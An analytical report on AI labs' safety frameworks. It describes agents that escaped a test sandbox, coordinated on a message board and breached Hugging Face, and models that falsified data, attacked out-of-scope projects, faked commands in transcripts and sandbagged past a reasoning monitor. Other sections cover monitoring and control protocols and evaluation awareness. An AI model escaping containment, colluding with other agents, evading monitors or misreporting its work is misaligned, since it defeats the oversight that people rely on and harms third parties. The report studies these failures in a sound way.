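The weakest of these results is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw in the task and used a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. While working on it, Astra also found and used two flaws that it could not have memorised, because nobody had reported them before.

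The strongest evidence comes from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also needed no more than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

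Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges.

People could therefore disagree about whether Astra fits OpenAI's definition. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI describes full attacks on two hardened targets, and a strict reader could say that two are not many. The rating looks reasonable if test results are a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model that breaks into a current browser and an operating system within two days could probably break into other systems with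 more time. If OpenAI was wrong, it was too cautious, and it took on the burden of stronger safeguards as a result.

Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons show how much judgement the higher thresholds require. The company has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and another for new ones, CB-2. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though with much less confidence than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it came to the same conclusion about the thresholds for Claude Opus 5, a less powerful model.

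These statements are consistent, because CB-2 requires a model to be able to replace a rare specialist, which is more than giving significant help. But judging that a model is probably below a threshold is a weaker standard than ruling the threshold out. As the evidence becomes less clear, a company that acts only on its best guess will let through some models that the stricter standard would have caught.

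### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on how far test scores translate into practical help comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease.

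The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is fairly close to OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what the public could get from them. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

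The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

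Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. More AI users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. This estimate was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is unclear whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's threshold.

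Models that rival experts on written tests helped novices little, partly because experts write the questions in those tests and include the details that matter. The novices often couldn't supply those details, and they had trouble recognising wrong answers. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

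The trial included models from Anthropic's Opus 4 series, so its results are relevant to the company's earlier decision to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic made that decision because it could not rule out significant help. The trial doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because its results are still consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement. The results suggest, however, that high scores on written tests should not count as proof that a novice could do the work.

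The trial could also overstate or understate the real danger. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and divided the process into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. More practised users might have got better help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

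Trials like this are slow, too. The last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. A company that wants such evidence before a release will usually have to rely on a study of weaker models and guess how much has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions the possibility of a test.

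Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of its samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. For example, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because Astra so often suspected a test, and because Apollo had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about how the model would behave elsewhere.

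Evaluation awareness mainly makes reassuring results less reliable. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This weakens tests for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, which is otherwise where they are most useful. But if Astra produces a working attack on a browser, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation.

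OpenAI has tested whether Astra could sandbag successfully. When researchers instructed it to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbagged in the tests OpenAI used for its ratings. But OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below Critical for biology depends on low scores, and therefore partly on the assumption that the model was trying.

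OpenAI's main response is to make tests more like real work. It took 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them in a simulated environment. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of Astra's responses, compared with 2.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and less than 1 per cent in the original work. Astra's rate was far below Apollo's figures, though the tasks were very different. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI counted only cases where neither model had mentioned a test.

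This is useful evidence, but it covers only awareness that a model puts into words. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he predicts that later models will get better at recognising tests and say so less. If he is right, the measured rate of awareness could fall while models actually recognise more tests.

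It is also unsafe to dismiss bad behaviour because a model thought the situation was fake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that seemed to include internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. But in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went beyond their instructions.

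In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

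## Searching for dangers nobody has listed

Capability thresholds and the tests behind them cover only harms that someone has already described. A model could gain a dangerous ability that no framework mentions, or use a familiar ability in circumstances nobody considered. Companies look for such dangers by asking experts what they have missed and by watching how models behave. They seem to have found more by watching models so far.

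### Asking what is missing

If Meta's workshops with experts identify a catastrophic outcome that the company had overlooked, or an overlooked way one could happen, it designs a new assessment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared company policies published up to September 2025, and Meta's came closest to a step-by-step procedure for finding unknown risks. Meta has since added loss of control to its list of risks, though it is unclear whether a workshop prompted the change.

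The other policies included less to help find unlisted dangers. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas, but described no formal method. Anthropic's policy had no step for identifying new kinds of risk before a release. Anthropic and OpenAI both used red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. These can reveal new ways around a company's protections, but they are not mainly meant to find new kinds of harm.

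OpenAI studies the abilities on its research list further and may decide to track them as a result. It has not yet moved any to tracked status, because its framework has had no new edition since the list began. The list also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. One good guess was "long-range autonomy", which was on the list for more than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the entry came with no threshold that would have forced the company to act.

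The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to follow a structured process for listing systemic risks, considering what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has. They must then write scenarios for each risk. Every developer's list automatically includes four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's legal framework covers exactly those four, so the open-ended part of the process has added no new category to it.

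The Code also calls for open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. This kind of testing looks for dangers in how the model behaves rather than relying on experts' predictions.

### Watching what models do

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. To look for unknown risks, the company simulates deployment, monitors models during training and use, and runs adversarial audits, which deliberately stress a model's behaviour.

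OpenAI simulated a deployment of Astra by testing it on employees' past programming tasks. Nobody wrote those tasks to expose a particular danger, so they can reveal problems that a purpose-built test would miss. But they represent only the work people gave to older models. If a new model is good enough that people trust it with quite different work, the simulation won't include that work.

Monitoring after release avoids that limitation. OpenAI accepts that some "unknown unknowns" appear only in the full variety of real use. It has described a method in which a reasoning model reads real conversations, looks for signs that the user was not helped, including unconscious ones, and tries to work out what went wrong. The method suits failures that frustrate people, but it seems much less suited to misuse, because a criminal who gets good help with a crime has no reason to react badly.

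Companies have also found problems by using their own models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI described issues it had noticed while using an unreleased model internally. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company took a "well loved system" down for further testing, even though this slowed its work. thezvi thinks such discoveries help if a company uses them to find the underlying problem, but warns that it is "sitting on a time bomb" if it only patches each symptom.

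OpenAI now has a regular process for publishing what it finds. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports are the clearest sign that observation uncovers such behaviour, though OpenAI still has to judge which behaviours could lead to a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

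Anthropic already lists sabotage as a danger, but no single test can rule it out, partly because models can recognise tests. Even a model with no plan to do harm today might act differently in a setting nobody has tested.

Anthropic writes sabotage risk reports, which combine evidence on how a model behaves in tests, how well it could hide its aims, and what the company's own checks would catch. Each report gives an overall judgement of the risk and explains where the argument is weak. In the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible.

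This form of argument can accommodate unexpected findings better than a pass mark can. For example, Anthropic later raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of misbehaviour in tests of something else. But the argument still depends on the company having thought of the main routes to harm, and on its monitoring working as described. OpenAI's experience in July shows how wrong a company can be about whether its monitoring works.

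### What happened in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without help. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and meant to keep them apart from each other.

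Agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software. They then used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

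METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents coordinated others and handed out assignments. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the group information.

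No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. The test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with more time to reason were more likely to take part.

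Most of these agents already had the correct flag because they had worked out how the test generated it. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had tried to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. This difference matters for prevention because restricting access to the answers would not stop a model that already has them.

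Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this influence between agents.

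### The warnings before the breach

The agents' behaviour did not appear suddenly in July. OpenAI's technical report describes a series of earlier signs, several of which reached its staff.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Left each other notes during training and got onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this around late May |
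| June 26 to 27 | Took administrator control of the software service and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the break-in, closed the routes they knew about, and let hacking tests resume |
| July 8 to 13 | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the attack |
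| July 16 to 17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | After Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 to 20 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and connect the agents to Hugging Face |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI says it should have responded faster to some early signals.

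OpenAI's framework covered only part of the danger. It tracked hacking, but it focused mainly on what people might do with a capable model, and in July there was no attacker. Its thresholds also describe what a single model can do, which makes it easy to overlook what hundreds of copies can do together.

The damage was far below the framework's bar for severe harm. But Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it could have been much worse if the agents had reached a hospital or a power grid. Observers told him that this was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

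OpenAI's internal testing had weaker protection than its public products because the company had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Because tests of maximum ability lack the usual restraints on the model, they need especially strong barriers around it. The research model was also never intended for release, so a review done only before launch would have missed it.

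OpenAI had security tools watching its network, but it had not turned on the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had, in effect, based its decision about monitoring on a mistaken forecast of the model's ability.

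METR's investigation did not cover an important part of this history. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. Their remit excluded the training incidents in May and OpenAI's handling of the breach. They could describe how the agents being tested behaved, but they could not independently establish why staff let the tests continue. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) consider the investigation's limits even more alarming than its findings.

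OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted in the report anything else it withheld that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, but acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in.

### Breaches in other companies' tests

In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to The Next Web. Meta and Google later disclosed breaches during their own tests.

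Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability involved was not on its main list. Its sabotage threshold comes closer, but a model can break into the wrong computer without trying to sabotage anyone, especially if a mistake in the test has left that computer within reach. The company was used to running tests, but its checks failed to catch the faulty set-up before models went beyond it.

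Meta and Google DeepMind both list cyberattacks, but they mainly describe how a model could contribute to attacks on the outside world. Neither listing cyberattacks nor a high test score ensures that the test itself is secure. Meta's Critical level can apply to a model still in development, but a small breach could happen well before a model reaches that level. For all three companies, monitoring tests as they run matters as much as listing cyberattacks.

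### Replaying July with new monitors

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations of its most capable models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Classifiers that need little compute first look for worrying patterns inside the model as it works. Another model reviews the cases they flag, and an investigating agent can then read the full transcript before the system alerts a person.

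The company tested this system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in before the agents reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

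The result is encouraging, but the test was done in hindsight on a known case. OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and used what it learned to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour, so they may still miss other kinds. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, also notes that OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

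An early alert also helps only if people act on it. On June 27, staff received an alert, correctly linked it to the test, and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rules try to correct this. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might well have led staff to pause the June activity if someone had rated it as severe.

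Transcripts may not be fully reliable. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the records that its scorers and monitors ultimately use, and it found little sign that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Even so, a monitoring system should have some evidence that the monitored model can't edit, such as the network records that OpenAI's system now consults for its most sensitive work.

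The feature most relevant to dangers that nobody has listed may be a random sample. OpenAI doesn't yet know how well its first layer detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer 5 per cent of the activity that this layer did not flag. If a new kind of misbehaviour escapes the first layer completely, and the system samples each piece of activity independently, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one example is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of pieces that contain the misbehaviour.

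| Pieces of activity showing the misbehaviour | Chance that the reviewer sees at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Random sampling would therefore probably pick up a long campaign like the one in July, but it would usually miss a single harmful act. The reviewer must also recognise the problem when it appears in the sample.

A real escape in September provides better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew beforehand what would happen. A model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By September, though, OpenAI was already looking for unauthorised internet access. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing the company's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to a brief account in РБК-Украина's *ИИ может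 взломать систему изнутри*.

### Can a list of abilities prevent accidents?

One way to read the July breach is that OpenAI foresaw the danger and should apply its existing safeguards earlier and more widely. Its framework covered hacking, and the company knew that its models could hack, but it had stronger protections for customers' use than for its own tests. It had even planned for unauthorised network access, which the isolated environment was supposed to prevent. The hundredfold reduction with ChatGPT's standard set-up supports this reading, as does the September escape that the new monitors caught.

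But this explanation leaves out much of what led to the breach. Some tasks may have been impossible, a shared service let separate agents communicate, and training had rewarded some models for getting round obstacles. Staff then saw part of what was happening and let the test continue. None of these is a dangerous ability, and a more detailed cybersecurity threshold would not have revealed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi. Misalignment concerns what models are inclined to do, which a list of abilities describes poorly.

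A list of abilities can still help prevent accidents, because a company can use it to judge how strong its barriers need to be. An isolated environment that holds a weak model may fail to hold one that can discover new software flaws. Lists are much less useful for predicting which ordinary mistakes will combine to let a model out. To catch those mistakes, companies need to investigate smaller failures before they become serious. The agents first accessed the internet without authorisation more than six weeks before the breach, so OpenAI had a chance to learn from that incident without having predicted anything.

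OpenAI's new monitoring rules still depend partly on how capable the company judges a model to be, since they are strictest for models at or above a certain level of ability. OpenAI has set that level low enough to cover many more models than before, which leaves some room for error. But if it underestimates another model, as it did in July, that model could also get less attention than it needs.

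METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents as well as the behaviour itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner, which would let other companies check their own tests for the same weaknesses.

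## Deciding whether to go on

Someone at the company has to use tests and threat models to judge whether to keep training a model, let employees use it or release it to the public. The companies name these people in their frameworks and give them a standard for acceptable risk, though none of the standards is numerical.

### Who decides, and by what standard

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models at the High level must meet this standard before release, and models at the Critical level must also meet it during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

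Google DeepMind's standard for going ahead is a reviewed safety case. The review puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but how much they must prove depends on how sceptical the reviewers are.

Anthropic makes its overall judgement in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report and other employees look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and which training and releases can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must describe the risk that each threat still poses after safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

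A company that weighs a model's benefits against its risks can reach a different decision from one that considers only the risks. Suppose two models, with safeguards in place, each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. One greatly speeds up medical research, and the other is only a slightly better chatbot. A company that asks only whether it has reduced the risk enough should treat them alike. A company that weighs benefits could accept the research model and reject the chatbot. It could also accept a much higher risk from a model it expected to do enough good. The people who estimate the benefits also run a business that profits from the release.

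Anthropic can deploy some models before a Risk Report covers them. Each report covers the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A public model released the day after that date could go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, if it is not significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed. A significantly more capable public model needs its own analysis when the company deploys it. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff may be using the model in the meantime. The next Risk Report has to explain how the company made such internal decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

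### The promise Anthropic replaced

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked more like OpenAI's. Each threshold required the company to have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic summarized the policy as a promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, with no exception for what rivals might do. It expected its highest research threshold to require at least enough security to stop a state from stealing its models. In 2025 it still described the safeguards it had set out as achievable with enough investment and planning.

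The promise had an exception, described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

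The table shows, in shortened form, how the February rewrite divides Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
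| New chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded and well-staffed attackers, probably with security designed to resist theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
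| Automated research | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong argument that no user (even one backed by a leading state), no insider (even the chief executive) and no model acting alone will become a likely cause of catastrophe |

The two columns are close together for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They are furthest apart for automated research, where Anthropic says it can't guarantee, acting alone, how safe such advanced AI will be. Its firm promises are weakest there, even though it warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

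Much of the work for that last threshold comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which the company grades its own progress. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, though it will try not to lower one just because it has failed to reach it. The rewrite left existing protections at least as strong as before, but Williams and Freund conclude that it weakened the company's promise to add stronger ones later.

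### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk before it continues. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

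Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own protection is worse than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

None of this covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and none knows how careful the others are. Amodei has said that leading US developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI complained in November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic would then struggle to show either that it has a clear lead or that all its rivals are safe. This gap in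 its policy is no longer hypothetical, since Anthropic told investors, also in November, that it had met its research threshold. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to its leaders.

Anthropic added a check for decisions that rest on competition. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little, it must also publish an explanation of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the industry's total.

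### The case for making promises conditional

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off. Some steps in its argument are stronger than others.

The argument starts from the claim that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, not just one. This is convincing for misuse, because a criminal whom one company turns away can go to another, but less so for accidents inside a company. If Anthropic's models might sabotage its research, a pause at Anthropic would reduce that danger even if every rival continued.

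Anthropic also assumes that other developers would carry on if it paused. Commercial pressure makes this plausible, but a pause could change what rivals and governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the joint action that Anthropic says is missing.

Anthropic then argues that if one company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That follows only if the company that stops is more careful than those that overtake it. Anthropic may well be right that it is more careful, but every developer has reason to believe this about itself, so a rule that lets a developer continue because it considers itself the most responsible would let all of them continue.

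Anthropic says a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The size of the loss would depend on how long the developer paused. After a month, it could still study nearly the best models available, but after two years it would be studying outdated ones.

If all these steps are correct, an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

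Even then, the argument supports a conditional promise, which the old policy already made in a footnote. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies give similar results when everyone's safeguards are known, but when they are unknown, the new policy favours continuing, whereas the old one favoured caution.

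### Honest revision or broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep.

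They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company may report bad findings more candidly if the consequences are less severe. Anthropic's admission to investors in November fits this explanation, though an admission with few consequences is also less useful as a safeguard.

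Critics call the rewrite a broken promise. They say Anthropic let people believe its commitment was binding, and some now have less confidence in its new commitments. They have good grounds, because anyone who read the summary of the 2025 policy would have taken it as a promise to hold back dangerous models, and the exception appeared only in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause.

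Honesty is a good reason for Anthropic to drop a promise it no longer expected to keep. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected for more than two years, while other developers copied the policy and lawmakers drew on it.

Williams and Freund argue that a company would probably face much less scandal for publishing a Risk Report that admits to high risk than for releasing a model without promised safeguards. They warn that other companies may now weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They also say Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. In March, they argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

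### How small additions become a large total

Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that other available models already pose. Suppose four companies sell similar models that help attackers equally well. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent with none of these models on sale and 3 per cent with one or more on sale, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, since withdrawing it alone would leave the chance at 3 per cent, even though the four models together have tripled the chance.

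The total can also climb one release at a time. If each company allows itself to release a model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the current total, and every new model adds 8 per cent, then every model can be released and the total keeps rising.

| Releases so far, all companies | Total risk (100 at the start) | Added by the latest release | Does it pass the company's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
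| 1 | 108 | 8% | Yes |
| 4 | 136 | 8% | Yes |
| 8 | 185 | 8% | Yes |
| 12 | 252 | 8% | Yes |
| 20 | 466 | 8% | Yes |

After five releases from each company, the total is more than 4.5 times as high, and no company has failed a test. A shared limit of 150 on the total would have blocked the sixth release.

Likewise, only an arrangement that covers all four companies in the first example could bring the risk back to 1 per cent.

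OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid the problem when they measure a model, because they compare the model with a world that lacks today's rivals. The problem can return when they decide how to respond to the result. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

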